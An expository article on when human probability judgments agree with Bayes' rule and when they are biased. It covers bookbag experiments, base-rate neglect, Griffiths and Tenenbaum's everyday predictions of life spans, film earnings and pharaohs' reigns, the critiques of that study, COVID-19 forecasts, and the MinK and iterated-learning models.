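# When human probability judgments match Bayes' rule and when they are biased

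## Bayes' rule as a standard for human judgment

Bayes' rule is a theorem in probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have used it as a standard for human judgment. They give people evidence, ask for a probability or a prediction, and compare the answer with the one calculated from the rule. The two are close in some tasks and far apart in others, and researchers have disagreed for decades about which result is typical. They disagree partly about how the mind works and partly about the standard itself, because the Bayesian answer depends on what the researcher assumes the person believed beforehand.

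### The rule and its odds form

In a classic laboratory task, two bookbags hold 100 poker chips each. One contains 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other contains 30 red and 70 blue. An experimenter picks a bag by flipping a fair coin, keeps the choice secret, and draws one chip from the bag, which turns out to be red. Participants then estimate the probability that the chip came from the mostly red bag.

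Before the draw, the coin gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.5. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true: 0.7 for a red chip from the mostly red bag, 0.3 for a red chip from the other. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H for the hypothesis and D for the data,

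P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The denominator is the overall chance of drawing red across both bags, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the posterior is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. If the experimenter instead picks the mostly red bag only one time in ten, the same red chip gives a posterior of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. The chip now probably came from the other bag, because the prior for the mostly red bag is lower.

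A second way of writing the rule is handier when evidence keeps arriving. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the United States Air Force, set it out as

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. With the fair coin, the prior odds are 1 and a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the posterior odds are 7 to 3, which is again a probability of 0.7. If the experimenter returns the chip and draws a second red one, the odds grow by another factor of 7/3, to 5.44 to 1, or a probability of about 0.84. A blue chip divides the odds by the same factor. If twelve draws give eight red chips and four blue, the blue chips cancel four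 of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips raise the odds to almost 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97, which many people find surprisingly high.

The odds form makes it easy to see that the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, and that a fact equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change one's opinion. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several items of evidence is correct only if the items are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. Edwards gave the counterexample of a murder in which the fatal blow came from behind and to the left, and the suspect was left-handed. Each fact is weak evidence alone, but together they are far stronger than the product of their separate ratios suggests, because left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left.

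### Coherence, stated facts and the world

Researchers have used at least three standards to decide whether a probability judgment is right, and a person can meet one and fail another.

The least demanding standard is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to agree with one another under the rules of probability. Someone whose probabilities are incoherent can accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Edwards defined a person's probability for an event as the amount they would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event happens. By that definition, someone who gives the three horses in a race probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would pay $1.20 for three promises, exactly one of which will pay out a dollar, and so would lose 20 cents whichever horse wins. Static coherence covers the probabilities a person holds at one moment, and dynamic coherence covers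 how they change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is the rule for making those changes.

Most experiments since the 1970s have used a stricter benchmark, the correct answer given the facts stated in the task. In the best-known problem of this type, 1% of forty-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If the 1% is used as the prior, Bayes' rule gives a 7.8% probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer, and researchers score any other answer as an error.

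Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, objected to treating the base rate as a person's prior. The 1% is a base rate, meaning how common the disease is in a population, whereas a prior is what one person believes given everything they know. A real patient knows more about herself than her age, and if she has several other risk factors, using the base rate as her prior would make her underestimate her danger. Two people with different priors can reach different posteriors from the same test and be equally good Bayesians. Mandel also noted that researchers who conclude that people ignore the base rate have already assumed that it is those people's prior belief, which oddly implies that people are ignoring their own opinion. He proposed calling the skill that such problems measure "statistical inference". A reply of 80% is still wrong for the problem as written, which mentions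 no other risk factors, but the objection limits what researchers can infer from that reply about how the same person revises beliefs elsewhere.

The tasks also require different kinds of thinking. *Beyond getting the numbers right* points out that a textbook problem supplies every number and asks the solver to find the operations that lead to the answer, as in an algebra puzzle. Judging which bag a run of chips came from needs no such analysis, yet researchers score both tasks against the same formula. Outside the laboratory, the numbers are usually missing altogether, which *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* describes as Bayesian reasoning "in the wild".

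Accuracy is a separate standard, met when a judgment fits the facts, however the person arrived at it. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called this "correspondence" and contrasted it with coherence. He used the pair to sort researchers into those who check judgments against one another and those who check them against reality. *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) traces how later authors stretched coherence to mean agreement with any formal model, including Bayes' rule, and stretched correspondence to include speed, low effort and even reproductive success. The narrow senses are more useful for probability judgments, since a quick or comforting estimate can still be wrong.

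Perfectly accurate probability judgments are coherent, because the true probabilities agree with one another. But judgments can be coherent and still inaccurate, as when a person gives rain in the Sahara tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.1. For any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens, under reasonable measures of accuracy. Whether more coherent people are also more accurate has to be tested by experiment, and early studies of doctors and professional economists found little sign that they are.

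In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) tested the link again, using a task with known probabilities. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts how often, in 1,000 deals, three cards from a standard deck would show various patterns, such as three different suits. The patterns in each set of three questions covered every possibility without overlap, so the answers should have added up to 1,000. The distance from that total measured incoherence, and the distance from the true frequencies measured inaccuracy. The team only correlated scores from different sets of questions, so that the same answers could not produce a link between the two measures. Of the 30 correlations in each group, 25 were reliably positive among novices, 16 among amateurs and 27 among experts, and none was reliably negative.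 Experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups. Coherence and accuracy are therefore related, at least for card probabilities, but too loosely for either to serve as a measure of the other.

### Good Bayesians who lose money

Someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still lose money if the prior or likelihood they assumed is wrong.

A bet on the two bags shows how someone with coherent beliefs can still lose money. Suppose that the coin is fair, one red chip has appeared, and a bookmaker charges 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bag is the mostly red one. Ann, who has the prior and the likelihoods right, values the ticket at 70 cents and doesn't buy it. Ben believes that the coin favours the mostly red bag nine times in ten. His prior odds are 9, the red chip raises them to 21, and he values the ticket at 95 cents. Carla knows that the coin is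 fair but thinks that the bags are split 90 to 10, so for her the chip has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the ticket is worth 90 cents. Ben and Carla both buy, and over many rounds they lose an average of 10 cents a ticket. Their arithmetic is correct and their beliefs are coherent. Unlike the bettor with three horses, who loses in every possible outcome, they sometimes win, and they lose on average only because Ben is wrong about the coin and Carla is wrong about the bags.

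*Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (Tauber et al., 2017) distinguishes two uses of a Bayesian model. When the model is a standard of optimality, the researcher takes the prior and the likelihood from the environment or the task, calculates the best possible answer, and counts any departure from it as a shortfall. When the model only describes what people believe and how they reason from it, the researcher looks for the prior and the likelihood that best account for people's answers, and a good fit does not imply that those answers are optimal. Ben's bets would fall short of the optimal model's answer. A descriptive model would recover his prior of 0.9 and predict his bets exactly, but it would not show whether that prior was sensible. Because researchers can choose the prior to fit people's answers, critics have also charged that Bayesian models can fit anything.

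Bayesian theory began as an account of how people should reason, and cognitive scientists now increasingly use it to describe how they do (Rescorla 2025, *Bayesian Models of the Mind*), which makes the two uses easy to confuse. Rahnev and Denison (2018) collected statements from well-known papers on perception that give the impression that people are essentially optimal. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argued that researchers are not justified in treating "probabilistic" as a synonym for "rational" or "optimal". *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports that people's reasoning about new situations generally agrees with Bayesian inference in models that a computer system builds for each situation from a description in ordinary language. The model's answers resembled people's about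 as closely as the answers of one half of the participants resembled those of the other half. This is strong evidence about how people reason, but it is not evidence that their conclusions were true, since the model was compared only with people's judgments.

### From intuitive statisticians to biased ones, and partly back

The phrase "intuitive statistician" comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who applied it to the perceptual system. Ward Edwards and his group at the University of Michigan turned the idea into a programme of experiments in the 1960s. Edwards had trained in psychophysics, where volunteers judge long series of lights or tones, and his studies of belief used a similar format. Participants in the bookbag task saw twelve chips one at a time and gave a new probability after each. They then learned which bag the chips had come from and began again, sometimes until they had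 made hundreds of estimates. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles with more than 160 experiments on people's statistical intuitions and concluded that probability theory could serve as the basis for a psychology of inference.

Edwards summed up the evidence in his 1968 chapter *Conservatism in human information processing*. He concluded that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but by too little. He had already tested a system for the Air Force that was meant to avoid this problem. People judged only the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence, and a computer multiplied the ratios. The system was at least twice as efficient as the next-best arrangement. In a smaller experiment with a known correct answer, the same method did far better than people who estimated the posterior odds themselves, and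 roughly as well as the ideal calculation. These results suggest that people judged single facts tolerably well but made errors when combining them.

Amos Tversky learned of this research as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. When he presented it at a seminar in Jerusalem at Daniel Kahneman's invitation, Kahneman did not believe it, because he knew his own statistical intuitions were poor. The two began to work together, and by 1972 they had reached the opposite conclusion, that man as a judge of evidence is "not Bayesian at all". They argued that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes produce large, predictable errors.

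Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a typical demonstration that people's judgments can depart from Bayes' rule. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" for the same sketch should differ between the groups by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44. This factor is the same however strongly participants think the sketch suggests an engineer, so the experimenters did not need to know participants' likelihoods. The two groups gave essentially the same answers, although participants who had no sketch used the proportions correctly.

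Edwards's participants had given new evidence too little weight, while Kahneman and Tversky's gave it so much that they nearly ignored the prior. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, attribute part of this reversal to a change in method. Kahneman and Tversky replaced the long series of draws with a written scenario and a single question, which made experiments cheap to run but gave participants almost no opportunity to learn. In a sample of 604 experiments, Lejarraga and Hertwig found that this descriptive style dominated the research after 1974. They consider the change one key to explaining the conflict, but probably not the only one. The later view drew far more attention. By August 2020, other publications had cited the 1974 article 15,159 times and Peterson and Beach's review 497 times.

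While this dispute continued, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a third approach in 1990, which he called rational analysis. The researcher identifies the problem a mental capacity has to solve, describes the environment in which it operates, derives the best solution, and checks whether people behave accordingly. Anderson applied the method to memory, categorisation and causal learning, where researchers don't ask participants for probabilities. Others later applied it to everyday predictions, such as how much a film will earn. Rational analysis made the environment part of the benchmark again, because the prior had to come from the world people live in instead of from a sentence in a questionnaire.

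Researchers have offered several explanations for why judgments match Bayes' rule in some cases but not others. People may judge well where experience has given them a matched prior, one that agrees with the real distribution of the quantity in their surroundings, and badly where it has not. They may make some errors because they are making the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Noise may distort judgments that are otherwise sound. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's distorted sense of probability comes from noisy internal signals that the mind decodes by Bayes' rule. The format of a problem may make the answer harder to find, since more people solve the mammogram question when it gives counts of women instead of percentages. People may also lean towards conclusions they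 want to be true, as when an optimistic patient gives her own risk factors too little weight.

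## Predicting life spans, film earnings and baking times

People can guess how long a 60-year-old man will live, or how much a film that has taken $40 million so far will earn in total. Neither number is enough to determine the answer, but most people also know roughly how long men live and how much money films make. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) tested whether such guesses agree with Bayes' rule when the prior comes from real records. Other researchers had already reported near-optimal inference in perception and memory, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum wanted to know whether conscious judgment was as different as Kahneman and Tversky's work suggested.

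### Nine topics, one number each

Two groups of undergraduates filled in a short survey as part of a booklet of unrelated experiments. The 208 students in the first group predicted film earnings, the lengths of poems, life spans and the reigns of pharaohs. The 142 in the second predicted the running times of films, the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes and time on hold on the telephone. Both groups predicted the lengths of marriages.

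Each student answered one question per topic, guessing a total from a single number that the experimenters picked at random from five values. In one question, a friend quotes her favourite line of a poem, which is line 5, and the student guesses the poem's length. In another, a cake has been in the oven for 35 minutes, and the student guesses the total baking time. The experimenters asked for intuitive guesses and discouraged complicated calculations.

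To estimate the priors, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected records from public websites in the second half of 2003. These included the earnings of 5,302 films, the running times of 233 popular ones, the lengths of 1,000 poems, the terms of 2,150 representatives, the baking times of 619 cakes, the reigns of 126 pharaohs and a complete life table. They used these records to calculate the best prediction for each starting value and compared it with the median of the students' answers. They did not tune this calculation to fit the answers, so the comparison tests whether the students' predictions were optimal.

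### Three prediction rules

Let t stand for the number in the question and T for the unknown total. The records supply the prior, p(T). The likelihood is the chance of coming across the quantity at t if its total is T, and here Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that every point between zero and T is equally likely. A man who will live to 80, for example, is as likely to turn up at 20 as at 70. The likelihood is therefore 1/T for any total of at least t, and zero for any smaller total, because a man of 60 can't die at 50. Bayes' rule then gives

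p(T | t) ∝ (1/T) × p(T), for T ≥ t,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This posterior covers a range of possible totals. As the prediction, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took its median, T*, which the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

Film earnings roughly follow a power law, p(T) ∝ T^(−g), in which most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. Multiplying by 1/T turns the exponent into −(g + 1), and the probability that the total exceeds T* works out as (t/T*)^g. Setting that equal to one half gives

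T* = 2^(1/g) × t.

The best prediction is thus a fixed multiple of the number in the question. For the film data, g is about 1.7, so the multiple is about 1.5. A film that has earned $40 million so far should finish at around $60 million, and one that has earned $6 million should finish at around $9 million.

Terms in Congress and the reigns of pharaohs come closer to an Erlang distribution, p(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/b), which rises at first and then falls away exponentially. The scale b determines how long a typical term or reign lasts. When the prior meets the likelihood, T and 1/T cancel, and the probability that the total exceeds T* is e^(−(T* − t)/b). The median is then

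T* = t + b ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.693. This rule adds the same number of years to any starting value, so a representative in her first year and one in his thirty-first have the same predicted time left.

Life spans and film running times have roughly bell-shaped distributions. No simple formula gives the median in this case, but a computer can find it numerically. Excluding infant deaths, life spans have a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The predicted life span is then about 71 for a man of 18, a little below the mean because the likelihood favours shorter totals. It is about 85 for a man of 75 and 101 for a man of 96. The prediction stays near the mean for young men, then rises for older men, staying slightly above their present age.

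Each rule gives absurd results for the wrong quantity, so a forecaster who relied on only one would make large errors on some of the topics. Applied to life spans, the film multiple of 1.5 would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 will live to 112. A forecaster who claimed no knowledge of the quantity could use a prior of 1/T, which is a power law with g = 1, and would then double every number.

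### How close the students came

| Quantity | Starting values | Answers analysed | Real distribution | Median answers against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans | 18, 39, 61, 83, 96 years | 197 | Bell-shaped | Match |
| Film running times | 30, 60, 80, 95, 110 minutes | 136 | Bell-shaped | Match |
| Film earnings | $1, 6, 10, 40, 100 million | 174 | Power law | Match |
| Poem lengths | 2, 5, 12, 32, 67 lines | 197 | Power law | Match |
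| Terms in the House | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 years | 130 | Erlang | Match |
| Baking times | 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 minutes | 126 | Irregular | Close |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 years | 191 | Erlang | Right shape, too high |
| Time on hold | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 minutes | 158 | In dispute | No benchmark |
| Lengths of marriages | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 years | None | Not used | Dropped |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum called the median answers for the first five quantities in the table "indistinguishable from optimal Bayesian predictions". As the starting value rose, the students' predictions levelled off for life spans, grew in proportion for film earnings and stayed a constant amount above that value for terms in Congress. People who ignored priors or doubled every number could not have produced three such different curves.

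Kahneman and Tversky's result with the engineers and lawyers still stands, because their participants neglected proportions that the experimenters had stated. The students relied on their own knowledge of the proportions, presumably picked up from years of watching films and hearing how old people were when they died. Together, the two results suggest that people may use what they have learned from experience better than what they read in a question.

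Each median comes from only about 25 to 40 answers, and each student gave one answer for any one curve. The curves therefore describe groups, and a group can be accurate even if each member remembers only a couple of examples. The paper also reports 158 answers about time on hold, although the group that received the question had 142 students, and does not explain the difference.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the question about how long a marriage would last because 52% of the students answered "forever". This made the median answer "forever" too, which left no number to compare with the model. The 52% agrees with the proportion of American marriages that don't end in divorce, so the students may have judged the risk of divorce well. But "forever" is not a forecast of duration, since a marriage that doesn't end in divorce still ends when one spouse dies.

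People can make good predictions even when a quantity's distribution doesn't fit a simple formula. Cake baking times don't fit one, yet the students' answers were close to the predictions based directly on the recipes.

Researchers had not agreed on a prior for time on hold. Traditional models of queues imply that long waits become rare exponentially fast, while several analyses from around 2005 favoured a power law. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore looked for the prior that best explained the students' answers. They found a power law with g = 2.43, which multiplies the time already waited by about 1.33, so a caller who has waited three minutes expects to wait four in all. Because they fitted the prior to the answers, this is the descriptive use of a Bayesian model and can't show that callers judge queues well.

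### The pharaohs' reigns

The students mispredicted the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum found the cause. The historical reigns fit an Erlang distribution with b = 9.34, so the best prediction adds 9.34 × 0.693, or about 6.5 years, to the years the pharaoh has already ruled. A pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should reign for about 17.5 in total. The students' answers followed the right kind of curve but were too high, and they varied more between students than on any other topic.

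The experimenters asked 35 undergraduates how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. The median of this kind of Erlang distribution is about 1.68 times b, so a typical reign of 30 years implies b = 17.9. The true b implies a typical reign of slightly under 16 years. With b at 17.9, the rule adds 12.4 years instead of 6.5 to the time already reigned, so it predicts a total of 23.4 years for a pharaoh 11 years into his reign. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum put this prior into the model, its predictions came close to the answers in the main experiment.

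The students were like Ben, who updated correctly on the red chip but was wrong about the coin. The evidence is stronger than for time on hold because the prior came from a separate question, not from the predictions it was used to explain. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggested that people reasoned by analogy to modern monarchs, whose reigns also end with death or succession. This would give students the right shape for the prior, but they may not have shortened the typical reign enough to allow for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. The experiment did not test this explanation.

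### Favourite lines and opening weekends

Griffiths and Tenenbaum based the prior on real-world records but did not base the likelihood on comparable data. They assumed "for simplicity" that a person is equally likely to come across a quantity at any point. Marcus and Davis argued that this assumption is false for both poems and films. They also accused researchers in this field of choosing tasks on which people do well.

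Davis and Marcus's *Data Set for Favorite Passages of Poetry* classifies 108 favourite passages collected from the Academy of American Poets. Of these, 40 came from the end of a poem, 24 from the beginning and 31 from the middle, and 9 were entire poems. A favourite line with a high line number is therefore probably close to the end of its poem. Marcus and Davis's *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* uses these passages to build a second model, in which a friend chooses a favourite passage and then names a random line from it. For any line from the 12th to the 200th, the model's best prediction is that the poem ends two lines later.

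They compared both models with the students' answers by counting only the lines still to come:

| Position of the favourite line | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' answers | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Model using poem lengths | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Model using favourite passages | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Counting this way also supports another of Marcus and Davis's objections, that a graph of totals makes the fit look better than it is. At line 12, the students expected eight more lines and the original model predicted four. On a graph of totals these forecasts appear as 20 and 16, which look fairly close, although the students expected twice as many remaining lines as the model did. A poem with a twelfth line must have at least twelve lines, so only the remainder tests the forecast. They also noted that the 2006 paper gave no statistical test to support the word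 "indistinguishable".

However, the table does not favour Marcus and Davis's favourite-passage model as an account of the students' thinking. The students' answers are closer to the original model at all five positions. At line 67, they expected 28 more lines, while the favourite-passage model predicts two. They apparently did not take into account that favourite lines cluster at the ends of poems. Their predictions for long poems were poor if the benchmark should include that fact, but fairly good if it shouldn't. The passages provide too little evidence to decide whether it should. There are about a hundred of them, half are four lines or longer, and Marcus and Davis themselves describe the data as noisy.

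The objection about films is more serious, since it doesn't depend on a small collection. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in all, so hardly anyone would have heard about it when its total was only $10 million. Someone who hears about a film now in cinemas will usually hear about one that has already earned most of its total, and should expect it to earn less from then on than the original model predicts. Suppose that the chance of hearing about a film rises in proportion to the share of its total that it has already earned. The best prediction then falls from 1.5 to about 1.3 times the film's current earnings, so a film that has earned $40 million should finish at about $52 million instead of $60 million. The students' answers agreed with the higher figure, so by that standard they were too optimistic.

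Griffiths and Tenenbaum co-wrote the reply, *Relevant and Robust* (2015), with Goodman, Frank and two others. They answered the charge that "optimal" had no fixed meaning by saying that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". They meant that a researcher can work out the best answer to one precise version of a problem without claiming that it is the only reasonable version. They also pointed out that their models of communication had used the same decision rule throughout, and complained that the critics had concentrated on work that was not yet "mature".

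In *Still searching for principles*, their response to the reply, Marcus and Davis conceded the point about communication but thought the remark about optimal analyses sidestepped the problem. Some other Bayesian models take the most probable value of the posterior as their answer, and some choose values in proportion to their probability, while Griffiths and Tenenbaum take the median. These methods can give very different answers. For the film with $40 million, the same posterior has its most probable value at $40 million, its median at $60 million and its mean at about $96 million. The median suits a forecaster who wants a small average error, and the mean suits one who wants a small average squared error.

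The 2006 result is stronger evidence that people adjust the form of their prediction to the type of quantity than that their predictions are the best possible. Whether they are the best possible depends on the likelihood and on the choice of the median. If the mean replaced the median, the constants would change, but the best prediction would still be a constant multiple of the observed value under a power-law prior with a g above 1, and the observed value plus a constant under an Erlang prior.

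### More than one observation

A student predicting from a single number could use a shortcut, such as adding half to any film's earnings, without making an inference. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2011) reported five further experiments in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference*. They varied people's prior knowledge and gave them several observations, some independent of one another and some not. They described some problems to people and let them experience others directly.

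Predicting from several observations is a harder test because Bayes' rule treats independent and dependent observations differently. Suppose that three friends heard about the same film at unrelated moments in its run, and that the largest figure any of them heard was $40 million. If the total were much larger, at least one of them would probably have heard a larger figure. With a power-law prior and n independent observations, the forecast is the largest observation multiplied by 2^(1/(g + n − 1)). For three observations and the g of 1.7, the multiplier is about 1.2, so the forecast drops from $60 million for a single observation to $48 million. If one friend had instead followed the film from day to day and passed on three figures, the first two would add no information to the last, and the forecast would return to $60 million. A person who always added half would predict $60 million in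 both cases.

People's judgments in the five experiments were consistent with the Bayesian model, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum took this to rule out some simple heuristics. They suggested mental procedures that might produce the judgments but did not claim to have identified the one people use.

### Forecasting a new epidemic

Students were unfamiliar with the pharaohs but could still borrow a prior from other rulers. People in China faced a harder problem in February 2020 when they tried to guess how long the COVID-19 outbreak would last, because few had lived through anything similar. In *Prediction From Minimal Experience*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 418 Chinese adults to forecast, once a day for 14 days, how many days would pass before the country had no new cases. The survey supplied no figures, so participants had to rely on what they had seen in the news. Participants joined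 in four rounds, so the 5,539 usable forecasts covered 40 days.

Local infections first fell to zero on 18 March. The average forecast was 12.5 days too long. Participants sensibly predicted a longer epidemic when the previous day's case count was higher and shortened their forecasts as the weeks passed, but they shortened them too slowly. Someone who believes in a fixed end date should take a day off the forecast every day, whereas participants kept moving the end date later. The average forecast never fell below 24 days, even when the true end was three days away.

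The size of the error depends partly on how the end date is defined. The question was about all new cases in China, but Lu and colleagues set the end date using only local infections. Imported cases can't explain the whole pattern, however, because the forecast end date was already moving later during the first 27 days, before China had reported any. Participants who scored higher on depression, anxiety and stress shortened their forecasts more slowly, though the relationship was weak.

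Lu and colleagues compared four explanations of how people arrived at their forecasts. In the first, a version of the 2006 model, people combine the time elapsed with a prior over the durations of epidemics. In the second, they use an epidemiologist's equations for the spread of infection and the effect of quarantine. In the third, they expect daily cases to rise and fall along a bell-shaped curve, and fit that curve to the news. In the fourth, they assume only that nearby days have similar case counts, so they give recent days more weight than distant ones.

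The fourth model fitted best by a wide margin. The 2006 model uses only elapsed time, so it could not reproduce the way forecasts rose and fell as case numbers changed. The epidemiologist's model soon settled on an end date, which participants never did. The best-fitting model is still a form of Bayesian regression, but its prior contains little more than the assumption that case counts change smoothly and eventually die down. People who have no durations to remember may therefore still reason in a roughly Bayesian way, but from a much vaguer prior.

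Case numbers fell during almost the whole survey, so Lu and colleagues repeated the task with an invented object that travels a certain distance each day and eventually stops. About half of the 63 participants saw distances copied from the COVID-19 case counts, and the rest saw a series that began identically but then stayed high for much longer. The similarity model again fit best, with the same settings for both groups.

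In a second experiment, 86 people did the same task after seeing a chart of how long 100 similar objects had travelled. The average was 43 days for some participants and 93 days for others. On the first day, people who had seen the longer durations made longer forecasts. Over the following days, the forecasts of groups that saw the same distances converged, even if they had started from different charts, while those of groups that had started from the same chart but saw different distances diverged. Bayes' rule requires this kind of shift as evidence accumulates, but Lu and colleagues did not calculate how large it should have been.

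## Whether individuals or only crowds know the distributions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the Bayesian model with the median of a group's answers. That median can be close to the best prediction even if no single student knows the distribution well enough to make that prediction reliably. Suppose that each student knows only how long one man lived, say a grandfather, and gives his age at death when asked how long a newborn boy will live. One student answers 58 and another 91. If the grandfathers are a fair sample of men, the answers vary as real life spans do, and their median falls near the median life span, which is the best guess for the boy.

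The students' individual forecasts are much worse than the group's. With a mean life span of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, a forecaster who always says 75 misses by about 13 years on average. A student who answers with a grandfather's age at death misses by about 18, because both the grandfather's life span and the boy's may be unusual. But the median answer of 30 such students falls within four years of 75 about 70% of the time.

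The 2006 data can't rule this out, because each student answered only one question per topic.

### Two memories and a rule of thumb

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) turned this worry into a model, in a paper that reused the title of the 2006 original and added the subtitle *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* They called the model MinK, because it takes the minimum of K remembered instances, and they favoured a K of two. A person then makes a prediction in four steps:

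1. Recall two instances of the quantity, such as two men's ages at death. The model treats them as random draws from the real distribution.
2. Discard any instance below the number in the question, because a man of 83 can't die at 74.
3. Answer with the smaller of the instances that remain.
4. If none remains, add 30% to the number in the question and give that as the answer.

Suppose that Dora predicts how long a man will live from two memories, a grandfather who died at 74 and a neighbour who died at 88. For a man of 61, she answers 74, the lower of the two ages. For a man of 83, she ignores her grandfather, who died younger than that, and answers 88. For a man of 96, she can use neither memory, so she multiplies 96 by 1.3 and answers 125. On a graph, her predictions look like a staircase. She answers 74 for both a child of 5 and a man of 70, and her answer jumps from 88 to 116 when the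 man's age rises from 88 to 89.

Other people remember other lives, so their staircases have steps in different places, and the median over a large group is much smoother. If life spans follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation above, the medians work out as follows:

| Man's present age | 18 | 75 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer of a two-memory group | 66 | 88 | 125 |
| Bayesian prediction | 71 | 85 | 101 |

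When the man is 18 or 75, the group's prediction is within five years of the Bayesian one, although each member knows only two ages at death. When he is 96, the group's prediction is far off. About four in five members remember nobody who lived that long, and those members all predict that he will die at 125. Mozer and colleagues acknowledged the poor fit for life spans and recommended a different percentage for that topic.

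The model still fitted the students' answers better than the Bayesian model on five of the eight quantities. Mozer and colleagues also found that the spread of the answers was more consistent with people relying on small samples than with people knowing the full distributions. They concluded that individuals may use simple rules and very few memories, and that the accuracy comes mainly from combining many people's answers.

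Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) pointed out in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that part of this success comes from the 30% rule. Under all three kinds of prior in the 2006 study, the best prediction approaches a straight line as the number in the question grows, so a rule that adds a suitable percentage to the number can come close to it. Mozer and colleagues could adjust the percentage to fit the data, whereas the Bayesian model had no adjustable parameters. A person who knows that adding 30% is reasonable for a film but absurd for a 96-year-old man already knows something about both distributions.

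MinK also oddly implies that people predict worse as they remember more. Someone who remembered thousands of films would almost always recall one that earned slightly over $40 million, and so would expect any film that had earned $40 million to earn little more. Mozer and colleagues had tried similar models whose predictions approach the Bayesian ones as memories accumulate. In those models, the number of memories made less difference to the fit.

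### Questions built from a person's own answers

Asking the same person about the same topic many times is a natural way to test whether individuals know the distribution, but a researcher doesn't know which two instances that person remembers. Estimating them from the person's answers would make the model far more flexible, and the estimates might not look like draws from the real distribution. Averaging over many possible pairs of memories would bring back the problem the test was meant to avoid.

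Lewandowsky and colleagues got around this with iterated learning, in which each response supplies the material for the next round. Researchers first used the procedure to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, people learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's responses became the next person's lessons. Some chains of learners began with a falling line, a curve or a random pattern, but within eight generations all of them reached a rising straight line, the relationship people find most natural.

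In the prediction version, one person gives every answer in the chain. A computer asks what age a 39-year-old man will live to. If the person answers 80, the next question about life spans uses a random age between 0 and 80. If that age is 22 and the person answers 67, the next age is between 0 and 67.

Such a chain should settle on the person's prior. As before, let T be the total and t the number in the question. Suppose that the person answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior, so that a total that seems twice as probable comes up twice as often. Suppose also that the answers have already come to follow the prior, p(T). The computer picks t uniformly between zero and the last answer, which is exactly the likelihood p(t | T) that the Bayesian model assumes. The number in the next question therefore has the probability

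p(t) = Σ p(t | T) × p(T), summed over all totals T.

The next answer, T′, is a draw from the posterior for that number, so its probability is

Σ p(T′ | t) × p(t) = p(T′), summed over all values of t.

The right-hand side is the prior again, so once answers follow the prior, they continue to do so. Griffiths and Kalish had proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a chain reaches this state from any starting point. Each random question loses some of the information in the original number, until the answers depend only on what the person believed beforehand. The later answers are a sample from that person's prior, and researchers can compare them with real records.

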